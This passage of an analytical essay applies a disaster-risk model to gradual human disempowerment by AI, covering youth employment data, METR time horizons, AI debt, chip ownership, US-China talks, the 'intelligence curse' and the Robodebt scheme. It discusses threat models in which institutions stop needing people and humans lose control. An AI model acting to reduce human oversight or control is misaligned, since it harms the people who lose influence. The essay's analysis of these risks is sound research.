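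The best-known evidence for the second step is from the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used records from ADP, a large payroll company. It found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% in relative terms since generative AI came into wide use. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. The comparison controlled for shocks that hit a whole firm, so a general downturn at technology companies is a less likely explanation. Other causes remain possible, such as firms cutting back after hiring too many young programmers during the pandemic.

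*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found that chatbots had spread widely in Denmark but had almost no effect on average earnings or hours. It linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours, and its estimates ruled out effects of more than a percent or two. The two studies are easier to reconcile if firms adjust first by hiring fewer newcomers, which would have little effect on people who already have jobs. Danish employers may also have reacted differently from American ones. The data in both studies predate the far more capable agents of 2026, so neither study can establish what is happening now.

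National totals are even less informative because many things affect them. Rohde cites official US figures for February 2026, when unemployment was 4.4% and nonfarm employers cut 92,000 jobs. AI might also relieve labor shortages. Siemens told a US Senate subcommittee in March 2026 that American manufacturing had more than 400,000 open jobs. If AI did work that employers could not find people for, it would displace nobody, but those employers might still come to depend on it.

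The next step may be visible in universities. Undergraduate enrolment in American computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse data that *Business Standard* reported in October. Over two years, those programmes lost 18% of their undergraduates and 27% of their graduate students. Total undergraduate enrolment, by contrast, rose slightly.

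Press coverage linked the fall to AI and the loss of entry-level programming jobs, but the enrolment figures do not establish a cause. Students may have been reacting to the end of an unusual hiring boom, or moving to degrees in AI or data science that are counted separately. Changes in the number of foreign students could explain part of the larger fall in graduate enrolment. Surveys of applicants who turned down computing would help identify the cause, as would a comparison with other subjects whose graduates do work that AI can do.

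The fall might also be harmless. If AI writes most code, a country may need fewer programmers, and teenagers may be sensible to choose nursing instead. The fall becomes a break in training if too few people learn enough to find out why an important system has failed. A student who started in 2026 will usually graduate in 2030 and need several more years to become an expert, so a shortage of experts could appear long after employers could have prevented it. Labour protections, apprenticeships and state funding could slow this process, and Rohde expects it to differ from country to country.

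### How fast AI improves and how fast institutions change

METR measures AI progress by the length of task that a system can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a "50% time horizon" as the time a human expert would need for a task that an AI agent is predicted to complete half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the AI works on it.

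As of March 2025, AI models' time horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019 (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold a year, compared with about threefold at the older rate. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

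Laws change much more slowly. The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force 39 months later, in August 2024, with many of its duties due to apply after that. ChatGPT appeared during this period, and the final law contained rules for general-purpose models that the proposal had lacked. Over 39 months, the time horizon would grow nearly fiftyfold at the seven-month rate and almost 2,000-fold at the 2026 rate.

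If the current trend continued, the horizon would double about 13 times during a four-year degree, reaching more than a century of full-time work. Nobody knows whether the trend can last that long, but even a much slower one could leave teachers unsure which skills their students will need.

Speed might produce unsafe conditions through this gap. An office might start using an AI system before there are rules for it or staff trained to check it, and then reorganise its work around the system. When the rules arrive, officials have to choose between disrupting a service that people rely on and accepting what the office already does. A law that required every office to test its fallback once a year would stay useful longer than one that listed approved models, because it would not depend on what the models could do.

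In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty in how long people needed for each task and found that the time horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less robust. For example, including people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January 2026 set, and estimated the times for the rest.

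Each doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth look less impressive, and growth at longer task lengths look more impressive.

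The more serious problem is that the tasks are tidier than most jobs. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some of that difference may come from how each company defines a task, but it is too large to ignore. The doubling time is good evidence of rapid progress on checkable work, mostly software, but much weaker evidence of how soon AI could run a ministry or a court.

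### Debt and the cost of slowing down

AI companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That is over twice as much as the year before and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank puts these companies' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion, and expects AI businesses to need even more finance in 2027.

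The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes this financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system has become more likely to spread to another. It does not claim that debt makes AI adoption harder to slow, so any argument that it does is an inference.

A company that borrows to build data centres must make regular payments, so it needs customers soon. It may cut prices, add AI to products people already use and oppose rules that would delay sales. Banks, pension funds and other investors also stand to lose money if demand is lower than expected. A government considering strict limits on AI would then have to worry about savings and economic growth as well as AI. AI investment has helped to support global growth.

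Part of this effect would exist without any debt. Suppose a data centre earns 8 a year and costs 5 to run, and its owner owes 6 a year in interest. The owner loses 3 a year by keeping it open but would lose 6 by closing it, because the interest would still be due. An owner who had paid in cash and owed nothing would also do better to keep it open. Once a data centre is built, it makes sense to use it as long as the income covers the running costs. Debt adds a deadline for earning the money and increases the number of people who lose if it doesn't come.

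Debt can also slow AI down. The Bank warns that these commitments could come under strain if investors expected less revenue from AI. Lenders might then refuse to fund new data centres, and a market panic could delay construction more than any law. In one week of November 2026, the companies in the Nasdaq composite index lost more than $4 trillion in market value, though prices partly recovered. But a crash would not necessarily reduce dependence on AI. Buyers who got a bankrupt company's data centres cheaply could sell computing at lower prices, and offices that had already lost their fallbacks would still need it.

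Debt is also a global pressure in *At Risk*, where it leaves poor countries unable to pay for reconstruction. With AI, the main borrowers are companies, but their debt may be connected to government debt. The Bank thinks demand for capital from AI investment may be pushing up interest rates around the world, and it separately warns that rising public debt reduces governments' capacity to respond to future shocks. A government that pays more interest has less to spend on inspectors, training or a system that works without AI, though nobody has yet measured how large that effect is.

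### Whether organisations set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the technology improves. Two of them had made a related argument in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that described the use of AI in safety-critical fields as lagging decades behind its invention.

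In medicine, for example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but each one still has to go through clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks. Ten times as many candidate drugs would not bring ten times as many cures. If ministries, courts and hospitals have similar limits, comparing METR's doubling time with the length of a degree exaggerates the danger, because institutions that are slow to make rules would also be slow to adopt AI.

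Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. In 2026, AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. But when they had agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test as models improve, which is sensible because such results go out of date quickly.

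This is a good reason to doubt that dependence will spread everywhere as fast as the best models improve. It is a weaker objection to gradual disempowerment, because Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require the change to be fast. If courts took thirty years to hand their decisions to AI, people could still lose the ability to take them back, though they would have more chances to notice and object.

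Much depends on whether human bottlenecks last, and they are more likely to last when an organisation's competitors have to be equally slow. If an insurer's AI system assesses a claim in seconds but an employee must approve each one, the employee is the slowest and most expensive part of the process. Competition then gives the insurer a reason to remove that step or reduce it to a click. The insurer can do this on its own if the review is only company policy, but not if the law requires a real review.

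Kapoor and colleagues would remove some bottlenecks. They point to resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers, and ask whether drug testing could become faster and more efficient. They accept that slowing change can give people valuable time, but object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. They would rather reform institutions and make society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. On their view, a hospital should keep the delays that give someone a real chance to catch a mistake and remove the rest.

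## Root causes in the distribution of power

If the law required every insurer to properly review each claim, no insurer could gain an advantage by skipping the review. But a government would have to want such a law and be able to enforce it, perhaps against companies that supply the AI its own offices depend on. It might also fear that rival countries without such a law would move faster. The next step back in the Pressure and Release model is to ask who holds power and resources, and which ideas make that arrangement seem reasonable.

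Three arrangements are possible root causes of the pressures towards dependence on AI. The entries in this table are inferences from the model's categories.

| Possible root cause | Resources | Power | Ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated ownership of computing power and capital | Chips, data centres and the money to build more | Owners decide who can use them and on what terms | Whoever pays for a technology may decide how to use it |
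| Rivalry between states without enforceable agreements | Chips and expertise that one state tries to keep from another | Nobody can force a powerful state to keep a promise | The country that leads in AI will lead the world |
| Institutions that serve people partly because they need them | Taxes, labour and military service | People can withhold these, or threaten to | People earn a share of wealth by contributing to it |

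To count as a root cause, an arrangement should be long established and should outlast the present race to build AI.

### Who owns the computing power

Advanced AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips, and few organisations can afford them. A hospital or ministry without its own chips has to accept the terms of a company that has them. If a handful of companies own most of the world's supply, they can influence which AI systems exist, what they cost and who may use them.

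The AI research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google alone holds about a quarter of all the capacity sold since 2022. About three quarters of Google's capacity comes from chips it designed itself, while the other four companies rely mostly on Nvidia. These estimates are rough because they compare chips by their maximum advertised speed and do not cover every owner.

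Owning chips is also different from deciding how they are used. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that Google divides its capacity between its AI laboratory, its other products and customers who rent it. Epoch AI reports that much of the world's capacity is not used by top AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, though their share may grow a lot within a few years. A developer with a long lease may have more say over a data centre's work than its owner. In September 2026, Epoch AI began publishing separate estimates of who uses the chips, described in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

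Concentrated ownership of chips could result from an older concentration of capital. Companies bought most of these chips in the past few years, and the five largest owners could buy so many because they already had money and data centres from businesses such as search, online shopping and software. If that concentration of capital is the root cause, a limit on how many chips a company could own would leave the same companies well placed to dominate whatever resource mattered next.

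Concentrated ownership of chips may also be irrelevant to whether people lose control. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions will stop needing people, which could happen no matter how many companies own the chips. A thousand companies with 0.1% each might compete more intensely than five would, and they would find it harder to agree on limits. Ownership seems more useful for explaining who would keep power if most people lost it.

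### Rivalry between the United States and China

No court or police force can make the United States or China keep an agreement about AI, so each may fear that slowing down would let the other pull ahead. The absence of an authority above states is a plausible root cause because it is much older than AI and would outlast the current contest, which is better described as a dynamic pressure.

Politicians and executives often cite this rivalry as a reason to develop AI quickly. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes President Donald Trump as saying, "Whoever wins with AI wins." When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually take the lead.

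The talks of autumn 2026 give some idea of what the US and Chinese governments can agree on. Chen (2026) reported in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that the September talks were to be their first official ones devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. After a summit in Washington later that month, they announced a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also set up a regular dialogue, which was to meet again by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

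*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions of the deal, which includes a dialogue for exchanging "views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about incidents. Neither limits what a country may build. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had adopted Trump's preferred term for AI, but China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue". The difference hardly matters for this deal, but it would if the two sides had to agree on which systems a limit covered.

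In mid-November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in other countries. Three days later, Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026).

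The most specific result, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, was an agreement between Trump and Xi that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he described the agreement in two ways, once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering only a "major military operation". Letting an AI system choose a single target without human involvement might violate the first version but not the second. Bessent also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

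Rivalry has not prevented all agreement, but the two governments have started with measures that require them to give up little. This is consistent with the argument that rivalry is a root cause, but also with the simpler explanation that serious agreements take longer than one autumn.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* accepts that distrust and strategic competition are fundamental, but argues that cooperation can fail even when leaders want it, because responsibility is split between too many offices. In the United States, the people in charge of those offices also change with each administration. Without agencies that can test models and decide what counts as dangerous, a leader's approval "produces a channel rather than a process". If this is right, hiring and training officials would help even while the rivalry continued.

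Companies may also have more freedom to slow down than the rivalry argument implies. Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed their development in September 2026, before the summit and without any promise from China. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that no competitive pressure "should justify recklessness". It is unclear how long such restraint can last. American firms also compete with one another, and would still do so if China stopped building AI. Rivalry between states therefore better explains why governments hesitate to restrain AI than why a bank or hospital adopts it.

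### Institutions that need people, and the "intelligence curse"

Kulveit and colleagues start from the idea that institutions serve people partly because institutions need people. Drago and Laine (2025) develop the economic side of this idea in *The Intelligence Curse*, arguing that states and companies look after ordinary people because they bring in money and can threaten the position of those in charge by voting or revolting.

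A state that taxes its citizens' income collects more when they earn more, so it builds schools, roads and reliable courts. Companies pay well for scarce skills they need. If AI did people's work more cheaply, states would collect their revenue from AI companies instead, and spending on people would no longer bring a return.

Suppose a year of schooling costs the state 10 and raises a pupil's lifetime earnings by 40. At a tax rate of 30%, the state gets back 12, a gain of 2. If AI reduced the rise in earnings to 10, the state would get back only 3 and lose 7. It would still pay for the schooling if ministers thought keeping parents' support was worth at least 7. The argument therefore depends on whether votes and the threat of unrest would be enough to keep the state funding schools when the extra tax no longer covers the cost.

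*The Intelligence Curse* uses this reasoning to answer the objection that people will always want human teachers. Parents may well want them, but the state would have less reason to fund the schools that employ them. A government could tax AI companies and give everyone an income, but it might fall behind countries that didn't. Rivalry between states could make the problem worse in this way.

For centuries, rulers have depended on the people they rule. This dependence is an unusual root cause because so far it has mostly protected people. They are vulnerable because the protection depends on rulers needing them, and AI could remove that need.

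The name "intelligence curse" comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do worse than those with more varied economies. Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" if it depends mainly on income from such a resource. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75%, while corporate taxes provide 11.5% in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Drago and Laine suggest that the intelligence curse is taking hold when a state's revenue becomes more like an oil state's. But Norway is among the best-governed countries in the world, so a change in revenue can't be enough on its own.

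### What happened to democracy in oil states

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997, with 2,183 observations of a country in a particular year. Each state had a democracy score from 0 to 10. In simplified form, Ross estimated

*D*(now) = *a* + *b* × *oil* + *c* × *minerals* + *d* × log(*income*) + *e* × *D*(five years ago) + other factors,

where *D* is the democracy score and the figures for oil, minerals and income are also from five years earlier. Oil and minerals were measured by the value of exports as a share of the economy. The other factors included the share of Muslims in the population and membership of the OECD. If oil harms democracy, *b* should be negative.

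A state as reliant on oil exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995 would lose about 1.5 points because of its oil, and one equally reliant on other minerals would lose 2.1. Exports of food and other farm products had no such effect. This supports the idea behind the intelligence curse, since farming employs many people and usually brings the state less revenue directly.

Ross also looked at why oil might have this effect. One possibility was that people who pay little tax demand less from their government. When Ross added the share of revenue from personal and corporate taxes to the calculation, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17%, so taxes may explain part of it. Government spending accounted for 7% and military spending for 6%, so most of the effect remained after each test. The link between taxes and democracy also disappeared after two or three years, which doesn't fit well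 with a theory about a slow change in how states treat their citizens.

The evidence on military service is even thinner. Ross found that states with larger armies were less democratic, the opposite of what one might expect if states serve people partly because they need soldiers. This is a weak test, because a large army may mean that a government relies on its citizens or that it represses them.

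The main weakness of the study is that it mostly compares different countries with each other. Two invented countries show the problem.

| | Oil's share of state revenue, 1950 | Oil's share, 1990 | Democracy score, 1950 | Democracy score, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 5% | 60% | 3 | 3 |
| Country B | 0% | 0% | 8 | 8 |

Country A, the one with oil, is much less democratic in 1990, but it was just as undemocratic before its oil revenue grew, so something else in its history may explain the difference. Researchers can address this with "fixed effects", which remove lasting differences between countries and leave only changes within each one. Ross reports in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant with fixed effects.

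Haber and Menaldo (2007), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, made this their main objection. They collected figures for ten countries on the share of revenue that came from oil or minerals, in several cases from the early nineteenth century onwards. They could then compare each country with itself before it became a major producer.

This comparison alone could miss cases where oil kept a country from becoming more democratic. If Country A's neighbours had no oil and rose from 3 to 6, oil might have held Country A back. Haber and Menaldo therefore also compared producers with other countries in the same region, and with a similar country where possible. They compared Venezuela, which found oil in 1917, with Colombia. Both countries were then poor and authoritarian, and they had been a single country until 1830. Haber and Menaldo found that dependence on oil or minerals had no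 general effect on democracy.

The first analysis had to leave out Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, which produced oil before they became independent, and Oman, whose type of government had never changed. These are some of the countries people usually mean when they talk about a resource curse. But a second analysis, which looked at changes within countries worldwide from 1961 to 2000, gave similar results. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, also found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on three measures of democracy.

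Researchers may disagree partly because they studied different places and periods. Smith and Waldner suggest in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the curse may exist only in some places, or only since the oil price rises of the 1970s. The United States and Canada became rich partly through natural resources and stayed democratic, and oil revenue arguably sustained democracy in Venezuela for decades.

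### How far the comparison with oil carries

The important question for AI is what happens to an existing state when its revenue stops depending on its people. Haber and Menaldo follow countries over time, which suits that question better than comparing different countries, such as Kuwait and Denmark. Their result should therefore count for more here, and it weakens the claim that new revenue by itself destroys democracy.

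Ross's results also suggest that rich countries would be safer. In his model, discovering oil worth $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its income had been $800 per person, but by only 0.16 points if it had been $8,000. Ross adds that large discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in countries such as Norway and Britain. The United States, where several of the largest AI companies are based, is richer than the hypothetical country at either income level.

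However, these studies measure things like competitive elections and limits on a leader's power. A country's score might not change if it kept both while its citizens lost influence over what the state did. They are also poor measures of how well a government looks after people. *The Intelligence Curse* cites research by Eibl and Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person and each kept the same autocratic ruler from the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers are more likely to build a welfare state when they face a credible threat of revolt.

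AI also differs from oil in ways that could make it more dangerous. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and serve in its army. AI and robots might replace them too, and autonomous drones could make a revolt hopeless. Oil eventually runs out or loses its value, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, but AI has no such limit. Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger for these reasons. They may be right, but no oil state has been able to do without its officials and soldiers, so we can't learn from oil states what would happen if one could.

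Other differences make the comparison less worrying. In a typical rentier state, foreigners pay for a resource and the money goes straight to the government. AI companies are mostly private and have many customers at home, so governments would have to tax them. Ross's measure of taxes includes taxes on company profits, so a state funded mainly by taxing AI companies would have counted as a taxing state. It would still have to bargain with taxpayers, although the most important ones might be a few companies.

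An AI company may also find it hard to keep its income, because a rival can build a better or cheaper model, whereas no rival can create a better kind of oil. If competition pushed prices close to costs, most of the gains would go to customers, leaving little profit to tax. Concentrated computing power would make this less likely, so the strength of the intelligence curse depends partly on how concentrated the ownership of chips is.

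The comparison also supports a rival account of the root cause, in which the quality of a country's institutions before the oil money arrives matters more than the state's need for its people. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption, when it found oil. Its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not.

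Drago and Laine accept much of this and think democracy is probably necessary to avoid the curse. They doubt many countries can match Norway, especially since global freedom had declined for 19 years in a row by 2024. The two accounts would be easier to tell apart if a well-governed country stopped needing most of its people's work. None has yet, and Norway still needs workers to pay taxes and run its services.

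### Whether the root causes are technical

Some people who work on AI safety look for root causes in the technology. Developers train a deep learning model by adjusting a very large set of numbers until it performs well, rather than by writing out its rules, and they can't yet guarantee how it will behave in a new situation. On this view, the first root cause is that companies rely on deep learning without knowing how to make it safe. The second is pressure to build the most powerful capabilities, and the third is that developers keep looking for more capable systems without having agreed where to stop.

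Each condition makes the others worse. For example, if a rival was installing a deep learning system to detect missiles, an army might install one too before anyone understood its weaknesses. Commanders would still make the final decision, but they might launch nuclear weapons because the system wrongly reported an attack.

Even this account is partly social, since the pressure comes from competition, ambition and curiosity. Companies also chose deep learning because it was the most effective way to make AI more capable. *At Risk* lists a lack of scientific knowledge among the dynamic pressures, and the first technical condition seems to fit there.

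We can compare the social and technical explanations by imagining that only one problem is solved. If researchers learned how to make every AI system obey its operator, a sudden takeover by AI would become much less likely, but people could still lose their influence gradually. If institutions instead had lasting reasons to serve people, but nobody understood deep learning any better, the missile system could still fail, though those institutions might have waited longer before installing it.

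The Pressure and Release model treats the technology as the hazard. It is therefore compatible with the argument that states and companies have competed for centuries without putting human control at risk, so the new technology must be the cause. However, technical conditions explain less about a gradual loss of control, because better engineering alone would not give a government a new reason to listen to people.

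## The Robodebt scheme traced back to its causes

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used an automated calculation to demand money from welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. The system spread people's yearly earnings evenly over the year and compared the result with what they had declared. The calculation was simple and involved no machine learning, so the causes of the harm lie mainly in the institutions around the system.

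The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, heard 115 witnesses. Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), calls the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Commission identified many causes but did not use the Pressure and Release model, so sorting its findings into the model's stages is an inference.

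### How the calculation went wrong

Australians on benefits had to declare their earnings every fortnight. By law, their benefit depended on what they had actually earned in that fortnight, so that people got help when they needed it. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, compared these declarations with yearly earnings from the tax office. If the figures differed and the recipient did not reply or could not explain why, the system spread the yearly figure evenly over the period the employer had reported, which was often the whole year. It then recalculated the benefit for each fortnight and claimed back the difference.

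Suppose, under simplified rules, that a student can receive a benefit of $500 a fortnight (all sums are in Australian dollars). She can earn $100 a fortnight before the benefit falls by 50 cents for each further dollar. She works full-time for 10 fortnights of the year and claims nothing. For the other 16 she has no work and receives the full benefit. She declares everything correctly.

| Per fortnight | 10 fortnights with work | 16 fortnights without work |
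|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $1,560 | $0 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| Earnings after averaging | $600 | $600 |
| Benefit due on the averaged earnings | Not claimed | $250 |
| Supposed overpayment | $0 | $250 |

Her yearly earnings are $15,600, or $600 for each of the year's 26 fortnights. On that income her benefit would be

500 − 0.5 × (600 − 100) = $250.

The system therefore calculates that she received $250 too much in each of 16 fortnights, or $4,000 in total. She owes nothing, but with the 10% penalty that the department could add, her bill is $4,400.

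If her employer had reported the exact dates of her job, the system would have spread her pay over the right 10 fortnights and found no debt. Averaging can work when pay is steady and the dates are exact. Officials had used it before Robodebt, but rarely, and usually with the recipient's agreement.

Many recipients did not have steady pay, partly because governments had encouraged them to take irregular work. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* quotes social policy researcher Peter Whiteford, who counted more than 20 legal changes since 1980 that encouraged part-time and casual jobs.

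In 2014, before the scheme began, the department's own analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from those that staff worked out by hand (Attorney-General's Department, *Summary of the report*, 2023). The summary does not give the size of the differences, but a method that so rarely produced the right figure needed checking before anyone used it to demand money.

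### The scale of the harm

Before Robodebt, staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the new online system.

The government eventually repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and, according to the Royal Commission, wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion. The sums may overlap, since *Accountability and justice*, a report that called for the Commission, puts all the illegitimate debts at about $1.73 billion, raised against some 433,000 people.

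In June 2026, a judge approved $475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, on top of an earlier settlement of $112 million. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. It also reports that some victims went without food and some died by suicide.

The scheme also failed to save money. The government had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years. The Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra* quotes the Royal Commission's estimates that running and winding back the scheme cost $971 million, and that the net cost was $565 million. These estimates imply savings of only about $406 million before costs, and they don't include the compensation of 2026.

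### The unsafe conditions

The department removed the checks that would have caught false debts. Previously, an officer who saw a discrepancy would review the file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, ask the employer for detailed pay records. Under Robodebt, a discrepancy alone could lead to a debt. To save staff time, the department pushed people to respond online and deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number out of its letters.

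The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. Recipients had to show what they had earned as long as five years earlier, even though the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had since closed. Letters went to old addresses, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people contacted the department. The department could therefore have expected most people to receive a debt by default. The debts were hard to contest because the notices did not explain how the department had calculated them.

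Officials disregarded legal advice as well. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. A brief to the minister in February 2015 said legislation would be needed. But the proposal that went to Cabinet the following month did not mention averaging and said no new law was necessary. In 2018, an outside law firm advised in a draft that this use of averaging was not permissible. Officials never had the draft finalised and did not act on it.

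Outside oversight did little to stop the scheme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, reported in April 2017 that the system's rules reflected the law. Ministers cited this report as proof that Robodebt was lawful. Members of an appeals tribunal set aside some debts because averaging could not prove them. The department corrected those cases but kept using the method for everyone else. It could do this more easily because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so one person's successful appeal did not help the next.

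Cabinet's approval was also a weak check. The proposal was one of 51 in the social services budget that year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that ministers on the relevant committee relied on summaries and usually paid little attention to the attached proposals. The summary of this proposal left out averaging, so it gave ministers no reason to question the scheme before they formally approved it.

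### Savings targets and staff cuts

The Royal Commission described a "powerful drive for savings" and strong pressure on public servants, including senior ones. The branch that proposed Robodebt was under pressure to carry out more reviews. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) recounts that an assistant director had reservations because nobody had tested the idea with policy experts, lawyers or outside groups. Another official shared these reservations but felt there was too little time. In the model's terms, the drive for savings and the haste were dynamic pressures that helped turn a doubtful idea into a working system.

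It is harder to tell whether staff cuts were a separate cause. The planned savings depended on having fewer staff deal with recipients, so a smaller role for people was part of the scheme's design. That doesn't show that earlier cuts had left the department unable to do manual reviews. When the online system failed, the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary workers to answer enquiries. Records of how many compliance officers it employed before 2014, and how many reviews each could complete, would help to answer the question.

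### Possible root causes

One possible root cause is the belief that people on welfare are a burden and probably dishonest. The Royal Commission found that welfare fraud was minuscule, but that ministers had given the public a different impression for years. It added that such rhetoric was not new and came from both sides of politics. Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* also emphasises the role of stigma. This attitude existed before Robodebt and could lead to another scheme like it, so it meets the test for a root cause.

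The weak position of recipients may be another cause. The department could deduct a supposed debt from someone's current benefit or take their tax refund. In 2016, Parliament also removed a six-year limit on legal action to recover such debts. The Royal Commission saw no reason to treat recipients differently from other debtors on this point. If a bank had sent false bills to its wealthiest customers, their lawyers would probably have challenged them much sooner. This comparison is an inference, but it fits the finding that officials had not consulted any outside welfare group.

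The table shows which links in the chain come from an inquiry.

| Link | Basis |
|---|---|
| Averaging without further evidence produced false debts | Royal Commission |
| The burden of proof led to debts by default | Royal Commission |
| The drive for savings led to the removal of human checks | Royal Commission |
| Haste and pressure helped officials bypass legal objections | Royal Commission and National Anti-Corruption Commission |
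| Earlier staff cuts weakened the checks | Inferred, with little evidence |
| Hostile attitudes made welfare a target for savings | Partly inferred from the Royal Commission's account |
| Recipients' weak position let the scheme continue | Inferred |

The idea came from the department's compliance branch rather than from ministers, though it closely matched what the minister had said he wanted.

### Where the two inquiries disagree

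The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, including Scott Morrison, the minister responsible for welfare policy in 2015 and later prime minister. In March 2026, the anti-corruption body found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading the Department of Social Services about averaging and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared Morrison and the other three.

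The two inquiries disagreed about Morrison's influence. The Royal Commission found that he wanted officials to find a way to proceed without new legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted his evidence that he never said so. It put more weight on the compliance branch's ignorance of welfare law, the branch's failure to involve the department's own lawyers properly, a rushed timetable and unreasonable pressure from a senior manager. Both accounts include pressure to deliver savings, so the choice between them mainly affects the minister's place in the chain of causes.

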